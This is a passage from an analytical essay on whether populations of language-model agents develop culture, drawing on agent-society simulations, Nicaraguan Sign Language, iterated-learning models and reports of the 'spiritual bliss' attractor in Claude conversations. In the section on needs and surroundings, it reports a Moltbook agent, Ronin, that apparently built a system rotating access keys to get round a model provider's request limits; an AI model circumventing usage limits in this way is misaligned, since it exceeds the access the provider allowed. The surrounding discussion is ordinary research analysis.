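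Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied selection among strategies that affect one another's results. They had three newer models write strategies for games about shared resources, instructing them to be altruistic or prosocial in some cases and selfish in others. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful peers. When the agents played in larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and the group did badly. Proponents of the mirror objection would emphasise that the prompts supplied both attitudes, but which attitude prevailed depended on how the strategies fared against each other.

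### What agents leave behind

If the model inside an agent stays fixed, any lasting change in a group has to build up outside the model. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, looks for such change in the texts that agents leave for one another. Each run began with 20 agents on a grid where food was usually scarce. The agents could send messages, share or steal energy, and reproduce, and none lived longer than 100 time steps. They could also create artefacts, named pieces of text that stayed in the world for others to read, edit or destroy. A run could last up to 3,000 steps, so artefacts often outlived their makers by many generations.

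Some of the artefacts look political. Late in one run, a "command beacon" told all beings to report to a certain location and threatened "decisive action" against those who refused. Manifestos for freedom followed, one of which declared that "Mandates are outdated", and another command then threatened destruction.

The most useful comparison is with a condition in which agents could write artefacts but could not see any once they were written. A separate language model judged which artefacts built on earlier ones. The longest chain of descent averaged 175 artefacts in the standard condition and 51 in the invisible condition, even though populations in the invisible condition lasted longer (about 2,250 steps against 1,670) and so had more time to build chains. Agents in the invisible condition also stole energy from one another far more often.

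This is close to the comparison needed to test the mirror objection, since the researchers closed one channel between agents and kept the model and the world the same. It is strong evidence against the view that interaction contributes nothing. The exact numbers are less reliable. There were only five runs per condition, and a chain of 51 among texts that no agent could see must have come from messages, agents' own memories or mistakes by the judge. Agents that saw no artefacts also had less to read, which may itself have changed their behaviour.

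A defender of the mirror objection can reply that the agents in *TerraLingua* were acting out roles the researchers gave them. Each agent had a set of personality scores, including one for dominance, so an agent that issued commands may simply have been following its instructions. The researchers also told agents in the prompt that they had "no set goal" and suggested that they might explore, cooperate, compete or fight. The conflict between a command centre and a freedom movement is also a very familiar plot, which the agents may have taken from their training data.

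The researchers tested some of this by removing parts of the prompt. Without personality scores, artefacts were on average just as complex as before. Without the passage about choosing goals, agents wrote fewer than half as many artefacts each, but the longest chains still averaged 152, so the accumulation did not depend on that passage. However, the prompt template for every condition began by describing the agent as "an autonomous living being" in a world shared with other beings, so the study doesn't show what the agents would have done without that description.

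It also doesn't show that the content was new. The judge scored each artefact's novelty against earlier artefacts in the same run, not against human writing. An artefact that read "Hello, I'm alive!" got the top score of 5 at the start of a run. Most later artefacts scored zero. A moderate critic, who holds that agents only rearrange what they inherited, can accept all these results.

### Running the same world ten times

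A single run of an agent society can't show which of its features would appear again. Alisch and colleagues therefore ran one world ten times from identical starting conditions. It contained 50 agents, each with a fixed persona and a memory it wrote itself. They had no task and were free to post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces.

In every run, the agents contacted many others at first and then settled into a few lasting pairs, which Alisch and colleagues defined as pairs in contact for at least seven hours in a row. Some pairs formed repeatedly across runs. To check whether this was just because some agents were sociable, the researchers reshuffled the partners in each run while keeping each agent's number of partners the same. Pairs that lasted in at least five of the ten runs were 2.7 times as common in the real data as in the reshuffled data.

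This finding supports the mirror objection at least as much as the opposing view. If the same two agents keep pairing up, their starting dispositions must matter a lot. Strong path dependence would have produced different pairs in different worlds. But the agents' personas do not explain the pairs in any simple way. Similar personality scores did not predict which agents would pair up, and similar persona texts predicted this only weakly.

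The first two hours of contact were more informative. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions were 1.24 times as likely as average to become lasting pairs, while some mismatched pairs were only 0.69 times as likely. Alisch and colleagues measured the emotions from the model's internal activity. Once they knew how much the two agents had talked in those hours, these measurements did not improve their predictions, so the amount of early conversation may explain most of the effect.

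The repeated pairings may also be specific to this set-up. They did not appear in ten runs with another model, Llama 4 Scout, or with three other sets of personas, although each of those sets had only five runs.

The better evidence for interaction comes from swapping memories. Alisch and colleagues added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to one world, later exchanged its memory or its persona with those of 20 ordinary agents, and gave the altered agents personality tests. An ordinary agent that received the authoritarian agent's memory moved about 60% of the way towards that agent, slightly further than one that received the authoritarian persona but kept its own memory. In a restarted world, agents that had exchanged memories and conversation histories began to act like each other from their next turn. An agent's accumulated history can therefore matter as much as its written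 persona.

But those memories reflect the authoritarian agent's persona as well as what other agents did, because it chose what to write down and how to word it. It was also the only donor in all 20 exchanges. A cleaner test would swap memories between copies of the same agent from two different runs, since the copies would share a persona and differ only in what had happened to them.

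## Whether recombining inherited material can make a new culture

A moderate critic accepts that agents influence one another but holds that they only rearrange what people made. This critic relies on the general premise that a culture made wholly of inherited elements is not new.

If recombining inherited material cannot make a new culture, then most human cultures were never new either. Early Christians took over the Jewish scriptures, and the Romans adapted their alphabet from one that had reached Italy from Greece. So the premise is either false or needs to be more exact about which kind of borrowing counts.

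The reply that the mirror objection proves too much removes one of the objection's premises, but it doesn't show that agents have a culture. A shuffled pack of cards also consists of inherited parts in a new order, but it isn't a culture, because nobody learns the order or passes it on.

### How old material becomes new

Researchers who study cultural evolution think recombination plays a large role in human invention. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that new ideas come more from societies of people learning from one another than from rare geniuses. They name lucky accidents, recombination and small improvements as the main sources. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan, and Gutenberg's contribution was to popularise existing printing techniques. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that they rely on chosen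 examples, since nobody has analysed a random sample of innovations.

Darwin and Wallace arrived at natural selection independently after reading Thomas Malthus and Robert Chambers and travelling among islands. Two language models that produce the same idea without contact may also have had similar inputs, but that doesn't make the idea any less of a discovery.

Copying can also produce improvements that nobody planned. Muthukrishna and Henrich describe a model in which most learners end up less skilled than the expert they copy, but a few end up better, and the next generation copies the best of them. If each learner has a 1% chance of surpassing the expert, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten learners and over 99% with 500.

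In *The Savage Mind* (1962), the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss compared makers of myths to a *bricoleur*, a handyman who builds with whatever is left over from earlier jobs. The pieces keep some of their old shape, which limits what he can build. The agents on Moltbook made a story about a cracking shell out of a lobster mascot, the outline of Genesis and a technical problem with memory. If Lévi-Strauss was right, human myth-makers have always worked this way.

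The same body of theory also gives critics an argument, because recombination needs people who know different things. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, argue that recombination has far more potential than luck or small improvements, and that it depends on differences in what people believe, know and do. A thousand copies of one model have very few such differences, apart from what their owners and histories have given them. Mixing models from several companies may not add many, judging by the similar answers that Jiang and colleagues collected. The theory therefore suggests that a crowd of similar agents will be less inventive than its size implies.

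### What deaf children in Nicaragua inherited

Nicaraguan Sign Language lets us separate fairly well what a group inherited from what it added. Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another and no established sign language. A school in Managua, which opened in 1974 or 1977 (accounts differ), then brought deaf children together, beginning with 25 pupils. According to *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil*, the school focused on teaching lip-reading in Spanish, but the children could sign outside the classroom and developed shared signs on the school bus and in the playground.

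The children brought *homesigns*, gestures that each had worked out with a hearing family. They had also seen the gestures that hearing Nicaraguans make while speaking. They had human bodies, a need to be understood, and whatever capacity for language children are born with, but no sign language to copy.

In *Children creating core properties of language*, Senghas, Kita and Ozyurek (2004) looked for structure in the new language that the surrounding gestures lacked. HealthDay's *Kids Give Language Its Shape* describes how they showed 30 deaf signers a cartoon in which a cat swallows a bowling ball and wobbles down a hill. The signers were in three equal groups according to when they had learned to sign. All the hearing people in the comparison group, and most of the earliest signers, expressed the wobble and the descent in a single gesture. Senghas and colleagues found that the children who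 created the language broke such events into basic elements and put them in sequence, following principles that the researchers did not find in hearing people's gestures.

Other researchers have questioned how large a step this was. Getz (2015), in *The Developmental Trajectory of Combinatorial Patterning in Nicaraguan Sign Language*, argues that splitting an event into parts is necessary for a system of combining signs but does not show that one exists. An abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography reports that seven deaf Turkish children who had never been exposed to a sign language often paired a gesture combining manner and path with a separate gesture for one of the two. A reanalysis of the Nicaraguan data found the same mixture, mostly in the earliest form of the language. Individual children can therefore begin to separate manner from path without a signing community.

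Kocab, Pyers and Senghas (2015), in *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language*, studied how signers show that a story has moved from one character to another. They asked eight signers from the first generation at the school and ten from the second to describe six short videos. The second generation used space to do this in significantly more of their stories, for example by shifting the body to one side for one character and to the other for the next. The two generations did not differ significantly in their use of non-spatial devices.

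One of these non-spatial devices is a point to the chest. People ordinarily point at themselves to mean "me", but these signers do it to announce that they are about to play a character. At the time of the study, researchers had not documented this use in any other sign language, so the signers had apparently given an old gesture a new grammatical function.

A critic might say that the structure came from inborn dispositions, which would make the language another case of contact bringing out an existing prior. That could explain what the two generations have in common, but it doesn't easily explain why the second used space more, since both presumably had the same inborn capacities and differed mainly in what they found when they arrived. The result is tentative because there were only 18 signers, but it rests on the right kind of comparison, between similar learners with different histories.

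### Needs, bodies and surroundings

Critics can repair the objection by arguing that people and models recombine material differently. People try out combinations with their own bodies and face the consequences when some fail. A deaf child whose classmates misunderstood a story, for example, had a reason to tell it another way. A model, on this view, samples repeatedly from one distribution that it learned from text, and a useless result has no consequences for it.

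Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) provide the theory behind this repair in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. They distinguish imitation from innovation, a distinction Gopnik and others later used in comparing large models to print and markets. They argue that innovation depends on checking beliefs against the world, for example through perception and experiment, and that nothing in the training of a large language model is designed for this. Accidental inventions support their point. Percy Spencer found the basis for the microwave oven when radar equipment melted a chocolate bar in his pocket, and he could hardly have found it by recombining existing text.

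The repair works well against a model that only writes, but less well against an agent with tools. When such an agent writes faulty code, the program fails, and the error message becomes part of the agent's next prompt. The model's probabilities haven't changed, but it now responds to something that was in no training text. In *Autoreflection*, the philosopher Holly Lewis (2026) quotes a Moltbook agent called Ronin, which wrote about hitting a model provider's request limits until it could no longer function. Ronin reported building a system that switched access keys whenever it reached a limit. If the report is true, Ronin was responding to its surroundings, although its need to keep working came from a job that a person had given it.

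The repair would also exclude a good deal of human culture. Yiu and colleagues themselves discuss *overimitation*, the tendency of children and adults to copy every step of a demonstration, including steps that do nothing. People can copy a practice this way for generations without finding out whether it works. The repair usefully distinguishes combinations that someone has tested from those that nobody has, but the cultures of both people and agents can include either kind.

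### Tests of imitation and innovation

Yiu and colleagues also tested whether models could innovate. They gave 42 children, 30 adults and five language models problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, which people associate with a compass but does not help, a teapot with a round bottom that could be traced, and a stove. In a separate imitation task, the researchers asked which object went best with the compass.

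| Who answered | Chose the object that goes with the usual tool | Chose the object that would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Random choice would give 33%. The oldest OpenAI model scored far lower on the second task, presumably because the association with the usual tool misled it.

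A second line of research used a machine that lit up and played music when certain blocks were on it. Sometimes one block was enough, and sometimes it took a combination. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by experimenting. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to models including ChatGPT and LaMDA, which did not infer the correct rule. The models had not chosen the trials, so this tested whether they could infer the rule from someone else's experiments. In some cases the models cited the group's earlier papers on the machine as the source of their answers.

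These results concern the models of 2023, and later work has superseded the tool experiment. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, point out that the experiment found a larger gap between adults and children than between children and GPT-4, yet nobody concluded that children cannot innovate. They wrote 20 new problems, so that the answers could not be in the models' training data, and added a second misleading option to each. When they told GPT-4o to evaluate each object before choosing, it got 85% right, less than one point below the average of 100 human participants. Without that instruction, it scored 12 to 14 points below the human average.

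On harder tests in early 2026, models were still better at choosing a suitable object than at identifying what made it suitable. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on problems that required them to name both the object and the part or property that made it suitable. The models often picked a plausible object, but performance dropped by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part or property. Models in the GPT-5 family were strong at logical reasoning but worse at finding unusual tools than the open model Qwen3-32B. A language model helped to build the database behind the answer key, so some of the drop may come from workable answers that the database lacks. Developers have since released stronger models.

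Choosing among listed objects is easier than inventing a tool. According to *Lomekwi* (2026), children can reliably use a demonstrated tool years before they can invent an equivalent one unprompted. But the 2023 results can no longer support the claim that language models only pick what usually goes together in text. A critic who wants to repair the objection by arguing that models lack ability needs newer evidence. Since every model in these experiments answered alone, even a perfect score would not show whether a group of agents had developed anything together.

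### Why new combinations are cheap

Defenders of AI culture sometimes point out that nobody had written a lobster scripture about computer memory before. This is probably true, but it is weak evidence. Suppose human writing contained only 1,000 cultural elements, such as baptism, lobsters, log files and pilgrimage. The number of ways to choose five of them is

C(1000, 5) = (1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion

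A million agents, each trying a different one of these combinations every second, would need about three months to get through them all. Even if people had already written about a billion of them, a random choice would be new more than 99.9% of the time, so a program that picked words at random would pass a test of novelty as easily as a prophet would.

The hard part is finding combinations worth keeping. In *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2017) treat innovation as a search for designs that can be made from a set of components. Using data from language, cooking and technology, they observed that which components are most useful changes as the set grows. An ingredient of little use in a small kitchen may become valuable once the cook has others to combine it with. So we have to judge an element by what it does in the new combination, rather than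 by itself or by whether anyone has combined it that way before.

### A criterion based on function

A better criterion for whether a group has made something new from inherited material has three conditions:

1. An inherited element takes on a function in the group that it did not have where it came from.
2. Members keep it because of that function.
3. Others learn it from them.

Pointing to the chest in Nicaraguan Sign Language fits this criterion well. It gained a grammatical function, it presumably lasted because it helped people follow a story, and signers in both generations used devices of this kind. A random list of five elements fails the first condition, and a myth that impresses everyone but nobody uses or repeats fails the other two.

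The "silent calculator" instructions in the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues are harder to classify. The instructions took on the function of saving tokens and spread because of it, but they probably don't meet the third condition, since the agents never communicated.

Asking members why they do something is not enough alone to establish the second condition. Muthukrishna and Henrich observe that people can benefit from a practice without understanding it, and that a ritual may even work better if they don't. An agent's explanation is even weaker evidence than a person's, because a model can write a plausible reason for almost any habit. The most direct evidence would be that the practice declines when it stops being useful.

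The criterion may also be too strict. Slang and decoration often have no function beyond showing who belongs, and driving on the left is useful only because other people do it. It seems reasonable to count belonging and coordination as functions, though this makes the first condition much easier to meet. A function can also serve someone outside the group. Medieval guilds had customs that protected their customers, and these were still the guilds' customs. So working for people does not disqualify what agents themselves develop.

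### Hadith scholarship as software security

Lewis's study provides the most interesting case for testing the criterion. A *hadith* is a report of something Muhammad said or did, and an *isnād* is the chain of people who passed the report on. Scholars check each link, for instance by asking about the narrator's character and memory. Agents have a similar problem with *skills*, which are packages of instructions or code that they can install. A malicious skill could expose an owner's passwords, so an agent has to decide whether to trust its author.

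Lewis searched an archive of about 290,000 Moltbook posts and 1.8 million comments from the site's first twelve days. The idea started on Moltbook with AI-Noon, an assistant to a Muslim Indonesian household in Singapore, whose set-up included Sufi traditions and prayer reminders. On January 29, AI-Noon described isnād as "one of history's earliest information error correction protocols". Within hours, eudaemon_0, an agent building a security tool for its owner, took up other Islamic terms from AI-Noon. It later popularised isnād as a record of who had written and audited a piece of code. On February 5, a third agent, Kindred_Stardust, credited eudaemon_0 with the idea and asked how agents could verify the isnād of their own memory files.

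There is good evidence that agents learned the idea from one another. Apart from AI-Noon's and eudaemon_0's own contributions, 4,618 posts and comments contained the word. Of these, 1,431 named eudaemon_0 and 34 named AI-Noon. Naming an agent doesn't necessarily mean crediting it, but so many independent writers would be unlikely to mention both an Arabic scholarly term and the same account. The other 69% named neither. Lewis treats this as lost attribution, though some of those agents could have come up with the comparison themselves.

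To judge how likely that is, we would need to know how readily agents without access to Moltbook compare code audits to hadith chains. *Not by transmission alone*, a paper on the role of invention in cultural evolution, suggests that how often a behaviour is reinvented may indicate how easy it is to invent. If isolated agents often proposed isnād as a way to vet skills, its popularity on Moltbook would be much weaker evidence that agents there learned it from each other.

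The case for a new function is weaker. The chains were applied to a new subject, code, but software developers already sign their code and talk about a "chain of trust", in which each verified component is used to verify the next. Agents may only have given an existing security practice a more memorable name. In one exchange, though, the hadith comparison helped to state a problem that is especially serious for agents. AI-Noon and eudaemon_0 discussed what would happen if most agents on the site ran on the same model, and eudaemon_0 replied that when every narrator is the same scholar, a longer chain adds no corroboration. A signature shows who approved a skill, but not whether those who approved it are likely to share the same blind spots.

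Lewis's evidence consists of posts and comments about vetting, so it doesn't show whether the idea changed what agents did. It doesn't count the agents that rejected a skill because its chain was missing, or compare security before and after the idea spread. For the same reason, we can't tell whether agents kept the idea because it was useful. Twelve days is little time for a useless idea to disappear, and eudaemon_0 wrote 6,534 posts and comments in that period, so the word may have spread because agents kept encountering it. Tom, an agent with its own blog, quoted one of its Moltbook comments about isnād there in March, so the idea outlasted the archive in at least one place.

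The choice of agents also limits the study. Lewis selected three for close reading because they posted faster than any person could and wrote accurately about their own workings. They can show that such behaviour occurs but not how common it is, and only eudaemon_0 is central to the isnād case. Two of its comments, each more than 700 characters long, appeared less than a thousandth of a second apart, which is convincing evidence that a machine wrote its comments. But an owner could have told the agent in advance what to promote, and a person building a security tool might well want the agent to talk about trust. Lewis also concludes that eudaemon_0 added AI-Noon's theory to its memory files. The posts show only that the vocabulary persisted, and the agent could have kept using it because it reread its own public comments.

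The analogy between hadith scholarship and software security may come from human writing. Lewis argues that early posts about Moltbook could not have come from training, because developers had fixed the models' weights before the site existed. This holds for facts about Moltbook, but both fields are much older, and Lewis does not check whether people had already compared them. If they had, AI-Noon could have retrieved the comparison instead of inventing it. That would weaken the case that the analogy was new, but it would matter much less for its later spread, because a borrowed idea can still become part of a group's culture. Lewis also interprets the agents' religious vocabulary as a metaphor for engineering principles, not as a sign that they believe in or follow the tradition.

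Another example from the same study is more original but does worse on the criterion. An agent called void_watcher posted a designed language named Moltspeak, which it said six agents had produced together. The language has four words for "I", including one for the current session, one for the model's weights and one for a self reconstructed from a summary. Its verb for "know" changes depending on whether the knowledge came from training, reasoning or someone else's claim. Some human languages also mark the source of a statement in the verb, but these pronouns fit a situation that people are never in. Other agents suggested changes, and void_watcher accepted some for a second version. It stopped posting two days after its first post, and the second version never appeared. Moltspeak recombined old material for a new purpose, but Lewis gives no example of another agent using it, so there is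 no sign that it became part of a culture.

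## Simple models of how priors and interaction shape a group

We can't tell how agents came to share a custom from how many of them share it. A group can drift back to what its members would have done alone, settle on what a few early members happened to do, or go much further in one direction than any member would have gone alone. Simple mathematical models show when to expect each result.

### Copying can bring back the prior

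Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed chains in which each learner picks up a language from the previous learner's utterances and then produces utterances for the next. Each learner begins with a prior probability P(h) for every possible language h. After observing some data d, it works out the posterior probability by Bayes' rule:

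P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Suppose each learner then picks a language at random with these posterior probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chance of finding a given language far down the chain approaches its prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke. If one generation's languages already follow the prior, the data they produce have probability P(d), and the next generation speaks h with probability

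Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = P(h)

where the sum runs over all possible data. The prior therefore reproduces itself. The first learner's language affects the chain only once, while the prior acts again at every step.

For a worked case, suppose agents leave handover notes for their successors. Under custom A the summary comes first, and under custom B it comes last. Every agent has a prior of 0.7 for A, reads one note by its predecessor, and follows its own custom in nine notes out of ten. An agent that reads an A note gives A a probability of

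0.9 × 0.7 / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.95

and one that reads a B note gives it 0.07 / 0.34 ≈ 0.21. If the predecessor follows B, the new agent adopts A with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.21, or about 0.28. In a chain that starts at B, the chance of A after n generations is about 0.7 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ).

| Generations after a start at B | Chance of A if agents sample from the posterior | Chance of A if agents always pick the likelier custom |
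|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% |
| 5 | 65% | 34% |
| Long run | 70% | 50% |

The last column differs because a single note outweighs the prior. Agents that always pick the likelier custom adopt the one they have just seen, and their errors are equally likely in either direction. If half of all notes were too short to show where the summary goes, the same agents would choose A whenever they read a short note, and A would settle at 92%. By Griffiths and Kalish's formulas, that figure is the same for any prior between 0.5 and 0.9. So the outcome shows at most which custom these agents favour, not how strongly they favour it.

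The return to the prior has some experimental support in people. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which chains of people learned a relationship between two quantities from one another's answers. Within one to four generations, their answers formed a rising straight line, whatever relationship the chain had started with.

It is less clear which column describes language models. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses such chains to find a model's priors, while acknowledging that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. The method depends on models sampling, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) gives a way to check whether a model chooses at random or deterministically. Developers can also make a model's choices more or less random with a setting called temperature, and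 at zero the program always takes the most likely token.

If agents do sample, a long chain of them ends up with the same mix of customs as agents that never met, which seems to support the mirror objection. But the agents in the chain still learn from one another. An agent adopts A 88% of the time if its predecessor follows A, compared with 28% if its predecessor follows B. Surveying the whole population would not reveal this influence, but comparing agents with their predecessors would.

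Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that makes a hypothesis easier to adopt. In a language model, that would include post-training and the owner's instructions as well as what the model absorbed from human text. A group that returns to its prior may therefore be returning to something a developer put there.

### Chance can fix the outcome

Suppose 24 agents each choose between two equally attractive labels for unfinished work. If they choose independently, the variance between runs in the share that picks label A is 0.5 × 0.5 / 24, or about 0.010. In roughly 69% of runs, between 10 and 14 agents pick A. If the agents instead influence one another until every run ends unanimously, with half of the runs at A and half at B, the variance is 0.25. The average share is 50% in both cases, so an experimenter who pooled all the runs would see no difference.

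Weaker influence gives a variance in between. If p is the average share choosing A, N the number of agents and r the correlation between the choices of any two agents in the same run, the variance is

p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)r] / N

With 24 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to 0.034, more than three times the figure for independent agents.

Suppose agents make their first choices from a prior that gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, then copy randomly chosen members of the group until everyone agrees. About 70% of groups will end at A and 30% at B. Someone who knew the prior exactly could forecast those proportions but not which custom a particular group would end up with, because that depends on who happened to copy whom.

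Copying with errors can also be path dependent if agents read notes from several others. Suppose each agent in a large group reads notes from three others, one note in ten is misleading as before, and the agent adopts whichever custom it sees most often. If x is the share following A, a note shows A with probability q = 0.1 + 0.8x, and the next share is 3q² − 2q³. If the share starts above 50%, it moves to about 94%, and if it starts below 50%, it moves to about 6%. Errors keep some agents following the minority custom but don't return the group to an even split.

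Even a chain that will eventually return to its prior may take a very long time. Griffiths and Kalish point out that if two languages never produce the same data and speakers make no errors, whichever came first lasts forever. In the handover example, the chain gets halfway back to the prior in less than two generations if the error rate is 10%, but takes about 145 generations if it is 0.1%. Agents can copy text exactly, so customs that spread by pasting might last as long as anyone observes them, even if the agents would prefer something else.

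For the mirror objection, the differences between runs matter more than the average. A critic who thinks interaction contributes nothing should expect a variance near 0.010 in the 24-agent case. A larger variance would count against that view, but only if the runs began alike. Anything that all the agents in one run share, such as an opening post worded differently for each run, raises the variance even if no agent influences another. The isolated agents used for comparison should therefore receive the same opening material.

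### Feedback can amplify a slight bias

Following the majority among three notes can also turn a weak preference into a near-consensus. Suppose each agent, choosing alone, picks A 55% of the time. A group of 25 then starts with a majority for A about 69% of the time, and a group of 1,001 does so more than 99.9% of the time. Once a large group has that majority, the rule raises the share choosing A to about 94%. This is collective bias. Naming-game experiments have measured it in language models, along with the effect of group size.

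Feedback can strengthen a tendency as well as influence choices. If each reply in a conversation were 10% more spiritual in tone than the message before it, the tone would be about 17 times as strong after 30 replies (1.1³⁰), yet the tendency would be hard to notice in a single reply. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions this kind of amplification, which it credits to Scott Alexander, as a possible explanation for the best-known case.

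That case comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or blank messages standing for silence. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process tends towards from many starting points, and Anthropic said this one had emerged without intentional training.

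Even in automated tests that gave the model specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, about 13% of conversations entered the state within 50 turns. When copies of the model could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude but had not reached the spiritual stage. The full effect therefore occurred only when the researchers required the conversation to continue.

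The conversations resembled one another because the copies shared a disposition, and each exchange strengthened it. The mirror objection is right that the disposition came from training, but a test of single replies would have underestimated how strong it could become.

Conversations between copies of later Claude models end differently. For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. The bliss ending appeared in 32% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Conversations between copies of Opus 4.6 ended in exchanges of single emojis 57% of the time. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5% of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.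 Human religious writing had not changed much between these releases, so changes in how Anthropic trained its models more likely explain the different endings.

Researchers outside Anthropic have reproduced the state but disagree with the company about which models enter it. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five 60-message conversations between copies of each of seven models. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each from a different developer, entered the state before the halfway point and stayed in it. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

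Sonnet 4.5 belongs to the generation in which Anthropic says the state had disappeared. The two studies may not have measured the same thing. Anthropic counted conversations that ended in long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emojis. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a language model sort each stretch of conversation into one of six phases and counted the last two (meditative language and compression into symbols) as bliss. Some of what Anthropic classed as a collapse into emojis might have counted as bliss under the second method. The opening prompts also differed.

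Lopez-Sola and colleagues then gave six of the models questionnaires about the nature of the world. After the conversations, the models were more inclined to say that nature is conscious and less inclined to favour mechanistic explanations. But the finished conversation was still in the prompt when they answered, so they could have been staying in character. The study doesn't show that the shift would persist without that text.

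Feedback doesn't always lead to extremes. Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When the copies had no assigned side, their opinions settled at a level typical of the model instead of growing steadily stronger.

### Chains of retellings

An older experiment shows how such drift depends on the task. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts along chains of 50 retellings, in which each agent saw only the previous agent's version. They tested six models on 20 starting texts written by people, with instructions to either rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They ran five chains for each combination of model, text and instruction.

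To find out where a chain was heading, they fitted a straight line relating some property of the final text, such as its positivity, to the same property of the first:

final = a + b × initial

If b is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point at a / (1 − b), and the starting text matters less the closer b is to zero. For example, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, a text that starts at 0 reaches 0.4 after 50 retellings and 0.48 after 100, and approaches 0.5 with further retellings.

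The pull towards the fixed point was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. A forum where agents may post whatever they like is closer to the first two tasks, so we should expect dispositions to show more there than in a group that passes on fixed instructions. Rude or hostile language fell to almost nothing within a few retellings. One retelling was often a poor guide to the later ones. For example, under the instruction to take inspiration, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at first, but after nine retellings Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic.

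Perez and colleagues also compared models before and after fine-tuning, a form of post-training. Fine-tuning moved the fixed points for length and difficulty, which is further evidence that the direction of drift doesn't come from pretraining alone.

With two of the Llama models, the chains' positivity scores split into two clusters. There could have been two stable states, with a chain's start or early chance events deciding which one it reached, as in the majority rule above. The straight line can't be used to test this because it can describe only one fixed point.

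### Where real agents depart from the models

Agents with memory files see more than their predecessor's last note. In the handover example, an agent that reads three notes by the same predecessor instead of one learns that predecessor's custom more reliably. A chain that starts at B then has a 32% chance of being at A after five generations, compared with 65% when agents read one note, although the long-run chance is still 70%. An agent that rereads its own old posts also breaks the assumption that each step depends only on the one before, and its first custom may last longer than the model predicts.

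The theorem also assumes that every learner has the same prior. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, a study of language change, cites earlier work showing that when learners with different biases share a chain, the stronger biases dominate the outcome. Suppose half of the agents in the handover example have a prior of 0.7 for A and the other half 0.01. If the two kinds of agent come in random order, A settles at about 22%, well below the average prior of 35.5%.

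Ko and Geiping found similarly unequal influence when they paired different models in debates. They compared messages by meaning and measured how far each model's last message had moved from where the model ended up with a copy of itself (0) towards where its partner ended up with its own copy (1). The average was 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Last messages vary from run to run, so this measure would show some movement even without any influence. Conversational habits are stronger evidence of influence. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and other models did so more when paired with it than with their own copies.

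Across 17 pairs, the two models' last messages were on average 23.6% closer together when they talked to each other than when each talked to a copy of itself. So the models kept much of their own character, but talking to each other made them more alike. To predict the result in a mixed group, we need to know which models talk to which, as well as each model's prior.

Selection can hold a group away from its prior indefinitely. Suppose the handover notes circulate in a large population, and agents who follow B are copied twice as often as those who follow A, perhaps because their projects succeed more. A then settles at about 46% instead of 70%. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* gives an example from research on language. Chains of learners who only have to reproduce what they have seen end up with degenerate languages, while chains whose members must also communicate develop languages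 that build complex meanings from parts. In the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, charging for each token led to "silent calculator" instructions, which shows that selection can also work on language models.

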